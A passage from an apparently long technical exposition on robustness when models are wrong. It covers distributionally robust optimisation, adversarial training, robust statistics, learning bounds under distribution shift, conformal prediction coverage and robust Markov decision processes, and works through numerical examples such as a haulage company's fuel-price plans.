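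Seiler found that some obvious remedies reduce the margins in Doyle's example, including adding more noise during training and using a reward that penalises deviations more or effort less. They reduce the margins because they increase d or f in the formulas. Noise also differs from a model error because it varies independently of the command, while a wrong gain multiplies every command by the same factor.

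Seiler changes the plant during training by multiplying its input by 1 + δ, where δ is a random number between −b and b, so the program has to find a controller that works for a range of gains. This restored the margins in Doyle's example and in a simplified model of a flexible structure. The engineer still has to choose b and decide where the errors enter. Random gains in each channel, for instance, would not have revealed the crossfeed problem in the example of Lehtomaki and colleagues.

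Robotics researchers often train controllers in simulators before using them on real machines. The gap metric helps explain why a simulator's accuracy is hard to judge. Recht notes that components with very different behaviour can look the same inside a feedback loop, which makes it impossible to identify their parameters. If a simulator modelled the runaway motor as the simple motor, it would still match recordings made under unit feedback to within about 2 percent. But it would predict a stable loop with the weak controller, C = 0.005, when the real motor would run away.

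All the theorems in this section concern linear systems, and neural networks are not linear. Recht argues in *Structured Uncertainties* that nonlinearity seldom makes engineering easier, so nobody should assume that a weakness of simple linear systems disappears in complicated ones. This is a good reason to test whether learned controllers tolerate wrong gains, delays and crossfeeds, though it does not show how often they fail. The mathematics of robust control is also hard for outsiders to learn. MIT's *Algorithms for Walking, Running, Swimming, Flying, and Manipulation* (2024) repeats the saying that "robust control is encrypted", and suggests that robotics and machine learning may be destined to reinvent many of its tools.

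## Decisions made for the worst model in a set

With the small-gain condition, an engineer can check whether a finished controller works for every plant in an uncertainty set. A planner can also build the set into the choice itself, by comparing options on their worst expected loss over the set. For a decision x, an uncertain quantity ξ, a loss ℓ(x, ξ) and an uncertainty set U of probability distributions, the planner solves

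min over x of max over Q in U of E_Q[ℓ(x, ξ)].

This minimax problem is called *distributionally robust optimisation*. Kuhn and colleagues trace it to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of how much stock a newsvendor should buy when he knows only the mean and variance of demand. The approach lies between stochastic programming, which minimises the expected loss under a single distribution, and robust optimisation, which minimises the loss at the worst value of ξ without using probabilities.

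Relying on one estimated distribution leads to a known problem, the *optimiser's curse*. Suppose a planner compares ten equally good options, and each estimated loss contains an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation 1. The lowest estimate will be 1.54 below the true loss on average, because choosing the lowest favours estimates that happen to be too low.

### The worst case in a Kullback-Leibler ball

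Hu and Hong (2013), in *Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization*, let U be the ball of radius ρ around the assumed model P, which is the set of every distribution Q with KL(Q‖P) ≤ ρ. Although the ball contains infinitely many distributions, the planner can find the worst one by solving the *dual*, an equivalent problem that involves searching over a single number λ.

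To derive it, fix a decision and any λ > 0, and multiply the density of P by e^(ℓ/λ). After rescaling, this gives a new distribution P_λ, in which high losses are more probable than under P. A Kullback-Leibler divergence is never negative, so KL(Q‖P_λ) ≥ 0. Writing out the logarithm turns this into

KL(Q‖P) − E_Q[ℓ]/λ + log E_P[e^(ℓ/λ)] ≥ 0.

Multiplying by λ, rearranging and using KL(Q‖P) ≤ ρ gives

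E_Q[ℓ] ≤ λρ + λ log E_P[e^(ℓ/λ)].

This holds for every Q in the ball and every positive λ, so the smallest value of the right-hand side is an upper limit on the worst case. The limit is exact, because if λ is such that P_λ lies at distance ρ from P, then Q = P_λ turns both inequalities into equalities. (If the loss is bounded and ρ is too large for such a λ to exist, the worst case is the largest possible loss.) The worst expected loss is therefore

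min over λ > 0 of λρ + λ log E_P[e^(ℓ/λ)].

For a normally distributed loss with mean m and standard deviation s, log E_P[e^(ℓ/λ)] equals m/λ + s²/(2λ²). The expression to minimise is then λρ + m + s²/(2λ), which is smallest at λ = s/√(2ρ). The worst expected loss is

m + s√(2ρ).

The worst distribution is also normal, with the same standard deviation and a mean shifted by s√(2ρ). Hu and Hong prove the corresponding result for losses that are linear in several normally distributed quantities.

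Suppose a haulage company must choose between two delivery plans whose losses depend on the price of fuel. Let ξ be the number of standard deviations by which the price exceeds its expected value, and assume that ξ is standard normal. Plan A's loss is 1 + 2ξ, which has mean 1 and standard deviation 2. Plan B's loss is 1.2 + 0.5ξ, which has mean 1.2 and standard deviation 0.5.

| Radius ρ | Worst shift in the average of ξ | Worst expected loss of A | Worst expected loss of B |
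|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.20 | 1.25 |
| 0.0089 | 0.13 | 1.27 | 1.27 |
| 0.02 | 0.20 | 1.40 | 1.30 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 1.70 |

Plan A is better if the assumed model is exactly right, but plan B has the lower worst-case expected loss once ρ exceeds about 0.009. A company that chooses B at ρ = 0.02 has a *certificate* of 1.30, meaning a proof that its expected loss is at most 1.30 under every model in the uncertainty set.

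The formula adds performance under the assumed model, m, to a sensitivity term, s√(2ρ), so minimax planners weigh both. At ρ = 0.005 they choose A, even though it is four times as sensitive as B.

A radius of 0.0089 corresponds to a shift of only 0.13 standard deviations in the average fuel price. The company would need about 225 independent price records before a shift that small reached two standard errors. So A is the better plan only if the company knows the average price quite precisely.

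Subgroups make larger radii easier to interpret. If a subgroup makes up a fraction α of a population, its distribution has a divergence of log(1/α) from that of the whole. A ball with ρ = 0.02 therefore includes only subgroups that contain at least 98 percent of the population. To include every subgroup that contains a tenth of the population, the radius must be log 10, or 2.3. At that radius, A's worst expected loss is 5.3 and B's is 2.3. Financial analysts use this worst expected loss as a measure of risk, called the entropic value-at-risk. *Distributional Portfolio Optimization (DPO)* (2026) gives its formula, which matches the dual above with ρ = log(1/α), and notes that it is never smaller than the conditional value-at-risk, the average loss in the worst fraction α of cases.

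For losses that are not normally distributed, m + s√(2ρ) is still a good approximation when the radius is small. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024) reviews a theorem that gives this result for bounded losses, with an error proportional to ρ. The paper also explains the worst case as a reweighting of the data. If P is a set of past records, the worst case gives more weight to records with above-average losses and less to the others, within a limit set by ρ. Reweighting cannot add a value that is absent from the records, so a ball of this kind does not protect a company against a fuel crisis if its records contain none.

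The method fails for losses with heavy tails. Hu and Hong prove that if E_P[e^(tℓ)] is infinite for every positive t, the worst expected loss is infinite for every positive ρ. Suppose a loss exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for large x. Replacing a fraction ε of P with values drawn from P's tail beyond x raises the divergence from P by at most 3ε log x, but raises the expected loss by at least about εx. With ρ = 0.02 and x equal to a million, ε can be about 0.0005, which adds at least 480 to the expected loss. With x equal to a billion, the addition is over 300,000. Hu and Hong note that heavy tails are common in finance and that many other distances have the same problem.

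### A penalty instead of a limit

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent adapted robust control to economic policy. In their version, the adversary may choose any distribution but pays for departing from the assumed model:

min over x of max over Q of E_Q[ℓ(x, ξ)] − λ KL(Q‖P).

The inequality derived above gives the inner maximum as λ log E_P[e^(ℓ/λ)], which equals m + s²/(2λ) for a normal loss with mean m and variance s². A large λ heavily penalises departures from the model, so it suits a planner who trusts the model. As λ tends to infinity, the problem becomes one of minimising the expected loss under P.

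*Distributionally Robust Rational Inattention* (2026) explains that the penalty and the ball agree when λ equals the *shadow price* of the radius, which is the rate at which the worst-case loss rises as ρ grows. This rate depends on the decision. At ρ = 0.02 it is 10 for plan A and 2.5 for plan B, which wins under the ball. With λ = 2.5, the penalised losses are 1.80 for A and 1.25 for B, so B also wins under the penalty. With λ = 10, they are 1.20 and 1.21, so A narrowly wins under the penalty.

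The two versions also respond differently to the size of the stakes. If the company doubles its fleet and both losses double, every worst case in the table doubles too under a fixed ball, so the ranking stays the same. With λ fixed at 10, the penalty quadruples because it grows with the variance. The penalised losses become 2.80 for A and 2.45 for B, so the company should switch to B. A planner who keeps λ fixed therefore becomes more cautious as the stakes rise.

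The penalised loss is identical to the *entropic risk measure*, which describes someone who fully believes the model but dislikes risk. An observer who sees only which plan the company chooses therefore cannot tell whether its managers distrust their price forecasts or dislike risk.

### Sets in which the inputs move

Under a Wasserstein ball, the adversary moves the values instead of reweighting them, by an average distance of at most δ. The moved values can be ones that nobody has recorded. In the fuel example, the worst expected losses are 1 + 2δ for A and 1.2 + 0.5δ for B, the same as under a Kullback-Leibler ball with √(2ρ) = δ.

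If the company assumed that prices vary only a tenth as much as they really do, the Kullback-Leibler penalty for each plan would also shrink to a tenth, because it is proportional to the assumed standard deviation. The Wasserstein penalty would not change, because it depends only on how steeply the loss rises with the price.

Blanchet and colleagues give an exact version for linear prediction. Suppose a program predicts y as the weighted sum θ·x of several inputs, its loss is the absolute error, and only the inputs can move. The worst expected loss is then

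average loss on the data + δ‖θ‖,

where ‖θ‖ measures the size of the weights. If the distance between two inputs is the largest change in any one of their components, ‖θ‖ is the sum of the absolute weights. Developers have long added such terms to the training loss to stop models from fitting noise, a practice called *regularisation*, and usually set their strength by trial and error. The theorem gives that strength a meaning, as the average distance that the inputs may move.

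*Adversarial training* limits the movement of every input separately. If each input may move by at most ε, the problem is

min over θ of E_P[max over ‖u‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(θ; x + u, y)],

where u is the change to input x and y is the correct answer. The limit on each input matters. With an average limit of 0.01, the adversary could move one image in a hundred by a distance of 1 and leave the rest alone, which adversarial training with ε = 0.01 rules out.

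Small changes to many inputs can add up to a large effect. For example, a linear classifier for images of 10,000 pixels, with brightness between 0 and 1, might give every pixel a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01. Changing each pixel by 0.01 in the unfavourable direction would shift the classifier's score by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1, which can be enough to reverse its answer.

For a neural network, the training program approximates the inner maximum. It moves the input a few steps in the direction of higher loss, pulls it back whenever it has moved more than ε, and then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered input. The search may miss the worst input, so a low training loss does not prove that the network is robust, and researchers have to test the trained network with separate attacks.

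### Sets built from groups

Sometimes developers know which part of their model is likely to be wrong. A hospital may know that its mix of patients will change while each type of patient stays much the same. Blanchet and colleagues describe uncertainty sets for this case, in which P is a mixture of groups and the adversary can change only their proportions.

Suppose 95 percent of patients are adults and 5 percent are children. One classifier is wrong for 2 percent of adults and 30 percent of children, and another is wrong for 5 percent of adults and 12 percent of children. The first has the lower average error, 3.4 percent against 5.35. If the adversary can choose any proportions, it will choose only children, and the second classifier will have the lower error, 12 percent against 30. The second also has the lower average error whenever children make up more than one patient in seven, so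 a hospital that can even roughly predict its proportion of children may not need to plan for a population of only children.

A large neural network can often fit every training example almost perfectly. Its training loss is then close to zero for adults, for children and for every mixture of the two, so minimising the worst training loss over groups or other reweightings gives no reason to prefer one such network to another, even if their errors on children outside the training data differ greatly. Moving the inputs avoids this problem, because a network that fits every training example can still make errors on inputs close to them.

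### Corruption before and after the decision

The statisticians who followed Huber also prepared for a worst case, but their methods reduce the influence of extreme data, while the adversary in a Kullback-Leibler ball increases it. Blanchet and colleagues attribute this difference to the order of events. In robust statistics, the data are already corrupted when the statistician starts work, and the aim is to do well on the clean distribution. In distributionally robust optimisation, the data are sound, but the world may change after the planner has decided.

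Suppose a gauge records river levels of 8, 9, 10, 11 and 62 decimetres, and an engineer wants a single estimate of the river's level, with squared distance as the loss. Minimising the average loss gives the mean, 20. If an adversary can reweight the five records freely, it will put all the weight on the record farthest from the engineer's estimate. The best estimate is then 35, halfway between the lowest and highest records, whereas a robust statistician would report the median, 10.

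The best answer depends on what caused the reading of 62. If the gauge failed, 10 describes the river well and 35 is far too high. If there was a real flood and floods may become more common, an engineer who can choose only one level should take that reading seriously.

Blanchet and colleagues also describe an *optimistic* problem that leads to robust statistics. The statistician chooses both the estimate and the most favourable distribution in a set:

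min over x of min over Q in U of E_Q[ℓ(x, ξ)].

In an example from Jiang and Xie, n readings have weights ωᵢ, and the statistician minimises the sum of ωᵢ(θ − ξᵢ)² subject to the sum of 1/ωᵢ being n². For a given θ, the best weights are inversely proportional to the distances |θ − ξᵢ|. Substituting these weights turns the sum into the square of the average distance, so the best θ is the median. In the river data, the record of 62 is 52 away from the median and the record of 11 is 1 away, so 62 gets 1/52 of the weight of 11.

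Chan, Van Parys and Bennouna (2024), in *From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics*, object that this formulation is "antithetical to a robust formulation". A statistician who assumes the most favourable distribution has no built-in protection. They say supporters justify the method indirectly, by showing that it reproduces estimators already known to be robust. The objection is fair for the median example, because the condition on the weights seems to have no other motivation. But Blanchet and colleagues also give a direct guarantee. If the true distribution has light tails, and U contains only distributions whose mean barely moves when a small fraction of the probability is removed, the optimistic estimate of a mean has the smallest possible error under contamination, up to a constant factor.

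Chan and colleagues instead derive robust statistics from a worst-case set. They assume the true distribution belongs to a known family, such as normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and unknown mean. Their set contains every member of the family that could have produced the data, allowing for sampling error and an adversary who moved a fraction α of the probability. A normal distribution almost never produces a reading 52 standard deviations from its centre, so such a reading must be corruption, and it has little influence on the set. For a broad class of symmetric families, this set is never wider than a confidence interval based on Huber's estimator.

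However, the set is hard to use. In one example, 70 percent of the data come from a normal distribution centred on 0 and 30 percent from one centred on 5. With α = 0.3, the set of plausible centres is two separate intervals. Chan and colleagues say that such sets are generally impractical to compute. They also leave open whether statisticians can justify the assumed family in practice. For example, if river levels do not follow a normal distribution, the method may discard a real flood.

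### Is the worst case too cautious?

A common objection to minimax decisions is that they perform too poorly when the worst case does not happen. At ρ = 0.02, plan B costs the haulage company 0.1 less than plan A if the average fuel price rises by 0.2 standard deviations, but 0.2 more if the assumed model is right and 0.5 more if the average price falls by 0.2 standard deviations. A company that thinks the rise and the fall equally likely would do better on average with A. The minimax rule does not take this into account because, like Freiesleben and Grote's scheme, it gives every reality in the set equal standing.

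Kuhn and colleagues connect the minimax rule to a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. Many people prefer to bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls over one with an unknown mixture, even when the odds on the second might be better. The rule fits this preference, but makes it extreme when the set of models is large. If any mixture is possible, the worst-case chance of drawing red is zero, and so is the worst-case chance of drawing blue. Someone who follows the rule would then pay nothing for either bet, although one of the two must win.

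Some sets that planners use are almost as broad. Scarf's set contains every distribution with a given mean and variance, including many that past data would rule out, and more data does not remove them. Sets defined by total variation distance have a similar problem, for the same reason that contamination can move a mean without limit. Chan and colleagues point out that if the loss is unbounded, the worst expected loss over such a set is infinite, however small its radius.

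Planners can shrink such sets by using what they know. The hospital's groups are one example, and Blanchet and colleagues describe another from investment. In an ordinary Wasserstein ball, the adversary can move all past returns equally easily. Option prices, however, reflect how much traders expect an asset's value to vary. The investor can use them to make the returns that traders consider uncertain easier to move and the others harder, so the adversary concentrates on plausible changes. Chan and colleagues argue more generally that the caution comes from assuming nothing about the true distribution, not from planning for the worst case.

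In some problems, planning for the worst case changes the stated risk but not the decision. Hu and Hong show that if the goal is to minimize the probability of failure, the best decision under the assumed model P is also best under a Kullback-Leibler ball around P. If the goal is to keep that probability below a limit, the planner only needs a stricter limit. With a ball of radius ρ = 0.02, a design that fails with probability 1.8 percent under P fails with probability at most 5 percent under any model in the ball. Similarly, Blanchet and colleagues report that using a ball of this type often leaves the Kalman filter unchanged and only raises its expected error. Caution then sacrifices little performance but also adds little protection. A planner who wants a different filter has to choose a different set, such as a Wasserstein ball.

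The most important choice is the radius. If the only worry is that the sample is small, the data can determine it. Blanchet and colleagues explain a rule in which the radius shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of observations. For a single estimated mean and 95 percent confidence, the rule gives ρ = 1.92/n. The worst expected loss is then about

m + 1.96 × s/√n,

which is the upper end of the usual 95 percent confidence interval. If the means and standard deviations of the two delivery plans came from n past records, the company would choose B with fewer than about 216 records and A with more.

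Blanchet and colleagues concede that a radius chosen this way introduces a bias of the same order as the random error, 1/√n, so in large samples ordinary minimisation often has the smaller mean squared error. They defend the method for small samples, for models with many parameters and for planners who care about more than the average error.

Choosing a Wasserstein ball large enough to contain the true distribution with high probability works badly when each observation has many components. With d components (for d above 2), the necessary radius shrinks only like n^(−1/d), where n is the number of observations, so for d = 10, halving it takes about a thousand times as much data. Blanchet and colleagues recommend a weaker requirement, that the ball contain at least one distribution for which the best decision is also best under the true distribution. The radius can then be much smaller.

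None of these rules gives a radius for a change that happens after the data end. The haulage company may know last year's average fuel price almost exactly from its records and still know little about next year's. Blanchet and colleagues accept that the choice of radius depends on how much risk the planner is willing to take as well as on statistics. In the fuel example, the decision depends only on whether the planner thinks the average price could rise by more than 0.13 standard deviations.

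## Learning guarantees when their assumptions fail

The haulage company had only two plans to compare, but a developer who trains a classifier picks one rule out of an enormous number. Learning theory provides bounds on how much worse that rule can be than the best one available. Like the certificates of minimax planning, these bounds are proven results that rest on assumptions, in this case about the data, the class of rules or the environment. Some bounds weaken gradually when an assumption fails, while others stop holding altogether.

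### Guarantees without a perfect rule

*Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning* (2024) describes the standard framework, *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning. A program receives n i.i.d. examples, each labelled 1 or −1, and a class of possible rules, such as all straight lines dividing a plane in two. With high probability, it must output a rule nearly as accurate on new data as the best rule in the class. In the *realisable* setting, some rule in the class labels every case correctly. The *agnostic* setting drops this assumption, so it allows for misspecification.

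Let L* be the error rate of the best rule in the class. Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, construct a learner whose error rate, with probability at least 1 − δ, is at most

L* + C × (√(L*r) + r), where r = (d + log(1/δ))/n.

Here C is a constant and d is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of points that the rules in the class can label in every possible way. For straight lines in a plane, d is 3. No learner can improve on this guarantee except by reducing C.

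For d = 10, δ = 0.05 and 13,000 examples, r is about 0.001. The table leaves out the factor C.

| Error of the best rule, L* | Further error allowed by the bound |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 percentage points |
| 0.1% | 0.20 |
| 1% | 0.42 |
| 10% | 1.10 |

With a wrong class, the learner therefore cannot expect an error rate below L*, that of the best rule in the class, and it approaches L* more slowly. If the class contains a perfect rule, doubling the number of examples halves the error above L*, but if the best rule is wrong 10 percent of the time, halving that error takes almost four times as many. A class that is only slightly wrong does little harm, because the two terms in the bracket are equal when L* = r.

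The learner does not need to know L*, so developers don't have to decide beforehand whether their class contains a perfect rule. But the theorem doesn't help them choose a sample size. The proof gives C = 700 million, so even with a perfect rule and d = 10, the bound falls below 100 percent only after about nine billion examples.

The proof turns a wrong class into a distance. For n inputs there are 2ⁿ possible ways to label them, and most match no rule in the class. Let ρ be the number of labels that the closest rule gets wrong. The learner hides one label at a time and predicts it from the others, which means choosing between two labellings that differ in one place. Mathiasen and colleagues show how to fix all these choices in advance so that the learner makes at most

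ρ + 120√(dρ) + 7,202d

mistakes over the n rounds. In an earlier construction by Long, the limit was 15(ρ + d), so each label that no rule could match might cause 15 mistakes. In the new one it causes about one, once ρ is large. This number is a sensitivity in the sense of a slope, with the distance to the class as the mismatch.

Agnostic guarantees still have two limits. First, they cover only the excess error over L*, so if the best rule is wrong 40 percent of the time, a learner that is wrong 41 percent of the time does well by this standard. *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (2026) also studies excess error, specifically how fast it can fall for each fixed distribution. Second, both works assume that the training data and the later data come from the same distribution, so the guarantees are agnostic only about the rule.

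### Training on one distribution and testing on another

Suppose a company trains a spam filter on the e-mail of its current users and gives it to a new one. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, use this example for a bound that does cover a distribution shift. Let S be the old distribution and T the new one, and let err_S(h) and err_T(h) be the error rates of a rule h on each. Then

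err_T(h) ≤ err_S(h) + D/2 + λ.

The divergence D is twice the largest difference, over all pairs of rules in the class, between how often the two rules disagree on S and how often they disagree on T. The last term, λ, is the total error on S and T of the *best joint rule* h*, the rule for which this total is lowest.

Combining three inequalities gives the bound. On the new data, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where h and h* disagree, so err_T(h) is at most err_T(h*) plus the rate of disagreement on T. By the definition of D, that rate exceeds the rate of disagreement on S by at most D/2. On S, the two rules can disagree only where at least one is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most err_S(h) + err_S(h*).

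If the filter is wrong on 5 percent of the old e-mail, D is 0.2 and λ is 3 percent, the new user's error rate is at most 5 + 10 + 3 = 18 percent. The actual rate may well be lower, since the bound allows for the case where every difference between the distributions raises the filter's error rate.

Ben-David and colleagues also prove a bound with total variation, but they prefer D for two reasons. First, nobody can estimate total variation accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. Second, total variation counts every difference between old and new e-mail, while D counts only those that could change how often two rules in the class disagree. Developers can estimate D without knowing which messages are spam, by training a second classifier to tell old e-mail from new. If the best classifier among those that mark where two rules disagree is wrong 45 percent of the time, D is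 0.2.

Guaranteeing the estimate takes a lot of data. For a class with d = 10 and 95 percent confidence, the theorem adds 57 percentage points to the bound if the developers have 10,000 messages from each distribution, and 7 points if they have a million.

λ is the more serious difficulty, because measuring it requires labels from the new distribution. Suppose the new user receives the same kinds of e-mail as everyone else but regards newsletters, a tenth of the total, as spam. Then D is zero, and a filter that was perfect for the old users is wrong on 10 percent of the new user's mail. The bound still holds, because any rule must misclassify each newsletter for either the old users or the new one, so λ is 10 percent. But developers could not discover this from unlabelled mail, however much they had. The bound replaces the assumption that the distributions are equal with the weaker assumption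 that one rule suits both, which developers often have to accept without checking.

A few labelled messages from the new user help. If the developers minimise a weighted average of the errors, with weight α on the new user's mail, this average differs from the new user's error by at most

(1 − α)(D/2 + λ).

With α = 1/2, the 13 points in the example fall to 6.5. A larger α lowers this limit but makes the result depend more on a small and therefore noisy sample. Ben-David and colleagues use the divergence, the sample sizes and the complexity of the class to derive the α that gives the best bound.

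### Robustness to a changed sample

A well-known theorem has "robustness" in its name but does not cover a wrong model. Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Robustness and Generalization*, divide all possible examples into K cells. They call a learning algorithm robust if, whenever a new example falls into the same cell as a training example, the trained rule's losses on the two differ by at most ε. For losses between 0 and 1, the average loss on new data then differs from the average training loss by at most

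ε + √((2K ln 2 + 2 ln(1/δ))/n)

with probability at least 1 − δ. With 100 cells, 100,000 examples and 95 percent confidence, the square root is 0.038.

The theorem compares the training sample with fresh data from the same distribution. The sample is what varies, so it is the modifier in Freiesleben and Grote's terms, while the assumed distribution stays correct. Xu and Mannor also prove that a weaker form of their condition is necessary and sufficient for good generalisation, which confirms that the property concerns generalisation rather than robustness to a wrong assumption.

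The proof relies on the share of training examples in each cell being close to the share of new ones. If the distribution changes, the limit grows by the sum of the absolute changes in the cells' probabilities. For a clinic that sends only dark photographs to a model trained almost entirely on bright ones, this sum could be close to 2, which is more than the largest possible loss.

### How much coverage a prediction set loses

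Some guarantees hold even when the predictive model is wrong. *Conformal prediction* adds a margin of error to the output of any model, however poor. Suppose a weather service has a temperature model and data from 99 past days that it did not use for training. It finds the size of the model's error on each of these days and takes the 90th smallest, say 3 degrees. Its forecast for tomorrow is then the model's output plus or minus 3 degrees.

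This range has at least a 90 percent chance of containing the true temperature if the 100 days, including tomorrow, are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Tomorrow's error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90 percent chance of being among the 90 smallest. A bad model makes the range wider but does not lower the probability that it contains the true temperature, which statisticians call *coverage*. The guarantee depends only on exchangeability, which all i.i.d. data satisfy.

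If the new data come from a different distribution, coverage can fall. Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, show that coverage changes by at most the total variation distance between the old and new distributions. This is because, once the service has fixed the 3 degrees, "the error is at most 3 degrees" is an event, and no event's probability can change by more than that distance. If the distance is 0.05, a promised coverage of 90 percent can therefore fall no lower than 85 percent. Contamination can bring coverage close to this limit. If 5 percent of new days are so strange that the error always exceeds 3 degrees, coverage is 0.95 × 90 = 85.5 percent. A service that is confident the distance will not exceed 0.05 can aim for 95 percent coverage to ensure at least 90 percent.

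Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, prove a more general bound that also covers data that drift from day to day or depend on one another. It compares the whole sequence of days with the same sequence after tomorrow and one earlier day are swapped. For independent data, the swap changes two days instead of one, which roughly doubles the limit on the loss of coverage, so for a distance of 0.05 the bound guarantees only about 80 percent coverage.

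Under the general bound, the possible loss of coverage is a weighted average of the distances between past days and tomorrow, so a forecaster can reduce it by giving old data less weight. On records of Australian electricity use, the ordinary method's coverage fell far below 90 percent for a long period, while a weighted version stayed close to 90 percent. Low weights leave less data to work with and usually make the ranges wider. If all weights are zero, every range is infinite, so no coverage is lost.

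Total variation can also overstate the loss of coverage. If a new instrument rounds the service's errors to two decimals, the total variation is 1, as in the earlier rounding example, so the bound allows coverage to fall to zero. But coverage depends only on how often the error stays below a threshold, and rounding hardly changes that. The *Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance*, the largest difference between two cumulative distribution functions, measures the most that this frequency can change at any threshold. For a standard normal quantity and its rounded version, it is about 0.002. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) derives coverage bounds from this distance. In one of its examples, the older limit on the loss of coverage tends to 2, which is useless because coverage cannot fall by more than 1, while the new bound still allows a range with 90 percent coverage.

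Because total variation is hard to estimate, Correia and Louizos also bound the average loss of coverage over all target levels by a multiple of the Wasserstein distance between old and new errors. For classifiers, a version of this bound needs no labels from the new distribution. The classifier scores every possible label, so the correct label's score, though unknown, must lie between the lowest and the highest. These two extremes limit how far the scores can have shifted. The limit may be loose, but reweighting the old data to reduce it also reduced the loss of coverage in their experiments.

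Coverage is an average over all cases, so it can hide a complete failure on a small group. In a hospital where 95 percent of patients are adults, a method can reach 90 percent coverage by covering 94.7 percent of adults and no children. If the hospital then opens a children's clinic, the distance between the old patients and the new ones is 0.95, and the bound no longer guarantees any coverage.

### The simulation lemma

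A program that acts on a learned model affects what happens next, unlike a temperature forecast, which does not change the weather. The program's errors can therefore build up over time, as they do in a feedback loop.

Reinforcement learning usually describes such problems as a *Markov decision process*. At each step, the program chooses an action in the current state s, receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on s and the action. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. Its *value* V(s) is the expected sum of all rewards from state s onwards, with the reward t steps later multiplied by γᵗ. The discount γ is below 1, so later rewards count for less. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no value can exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 for γ = 0.99.

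Suppose the developers know the rewards, but their model's probabilities for the next state differ from the true ones by a total variation of up to ε in every state. The *simulation lemma*, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, limits the resulting error in the value of any policy. Let p and p̂ be the true and modelled probabilities of the next state, V and V̂ the true and modelled values, and Δ the largest difference between V and V̂ in any state. The reward in the current state is the same in both, so

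V(s) − V̂(s) = γ Σ (p − p̂)V̂ + γ Σ p(V − V̂),

where each sum runs over the possible next states. Since V̂ lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), moving a probability of ε changes its average by at most ε/(1 − γ). The other sum is an average of differences that are at most Δ. Together these give Δ ≤ γε/(1 − γ) + γΔ, and solving for Δ gives

Δ ≤ γε/(1 − γ)².

For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, one step contributes at most 0.099, but the total can reach 9.9 out of 100, a hundred times as much.

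Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, found that this limit is too high for larger errors. The derivation adds a new error of ε at every step as if all the probability were still available to go wrong, although some of it already has. Lobel and Parr instead track the probability that the model and reality still share after t steps, which is at least (1 − ε)ᵗ. This leads to the exact worst case,

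1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε)).

| Error ε in total variation | Original limit | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.1 | 990 | 90.8 |

The worst case can arise, for example, when a model assumes that a machine earning 1 per step never breaks, which gives it a value of 100. If the machine actually has a 0.001 probability of breaking permanently at each step, its true value is 91.0. Recordings of a few hundred steps would probably contain no breakdown.

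Developers usually want to find the best policy rather than estimate the value of a given one. The model's estimate may be 9.0 too high for the policy it ranks first and 9.0 too low for the best policy, so the first-ranked policy can be worth up to 18.0 less than the best one.

Because the worst case is exact and a better proof can't improve it, *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) argues that improvements have to come from how developers train the simulator. The derivation leaves room for this because the one-step error, Σ (p − p̂)V̂, is zero if the misplaced probability only moves between states of equal value. A driving simulator could get the colour of other cars wrong half the time without affecting any sensible policy's value, while an error of 0.001 in the probability of brake failure might matter a great deal, even though it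 is smaller in total variation.

### Robust Markov decision processes

A planner who distrusts the transition probabilities can also build the distrust into the policy. In a *robust Markov decision process*, every state s and action a has its own uncertainty set U(s, a) of possible probabilities for the next state, and the planner looks for the policy with the best worst-case value. That value satisfies

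V(s) = max over a of min over p in U(s, a) of [R(s, a) + γ Σ pV],

where R(s, a) is the reward and the sum again runs over the next states. This is the minimax problem of the haulage company, repeated at every step. If each set is a Kullback-Leibler ball, the planner can solve each inner minimum with Hu and Hong's dual.

For the machine, suppose U contains every distribution within a total variation distance of 0.001 from the model. The worst of these shifts 0.001 of probability from "working" to "broken" at every step, which gives a robust value of 91.0, the same as in the simulation lemma's worst case. A planner could use this value to compare the machine fairly with one that earns 0.95 per step and certainly never breaks. The second machine's value is 95, so the planner would choose it, even though the first has the higher value under the ordinary model.

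The sets are separate for each state to keep the problem solvable. The adversary's choice in one state then doesn't affect its options elsewhere, so a program can start from rough values and apply the equation repeatedly until the values converge. If one unknown quantity affected several states at once, the worst choice in each state would depend on the choices in all the others. No efficient algorithm is known for general sets of that kind.

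The drawback is that the adversary can combine errors that never occur together. Suppose a drone flies to a customer and back in a steady wind of unknown direction. It has a 10 percent chance of failing on the leg with a headwind and never fails on the other, so the round trip fails 10 percent of the time whichever way the wind blows. With a separate set for each leg, however, the adversary can choose a headwind both ways, and the worst case rises to 1 − 0.9² = 19 percent. A planner who could instead send a van that fails on 15 percent of trips would then wrongly choose the van. The 19 percent figure would be correct if the wind could reverse between legs.

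*Value Mirror Descent for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also assumes a limit τ on the model's error for each state-action pair separately. The error is the sum of the absolute differences between the true and modelled probabilities, which is twice the total variation. According to the paper, developers who estimate the model from independent observations of the real environment can use statistical theory to bound τ with high probability. If they use an inaccurate simulator instead, τ may remain unknown, and choosing the radius is then as hard as it was for next year's fuel price.

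### When the features are slightly wrong

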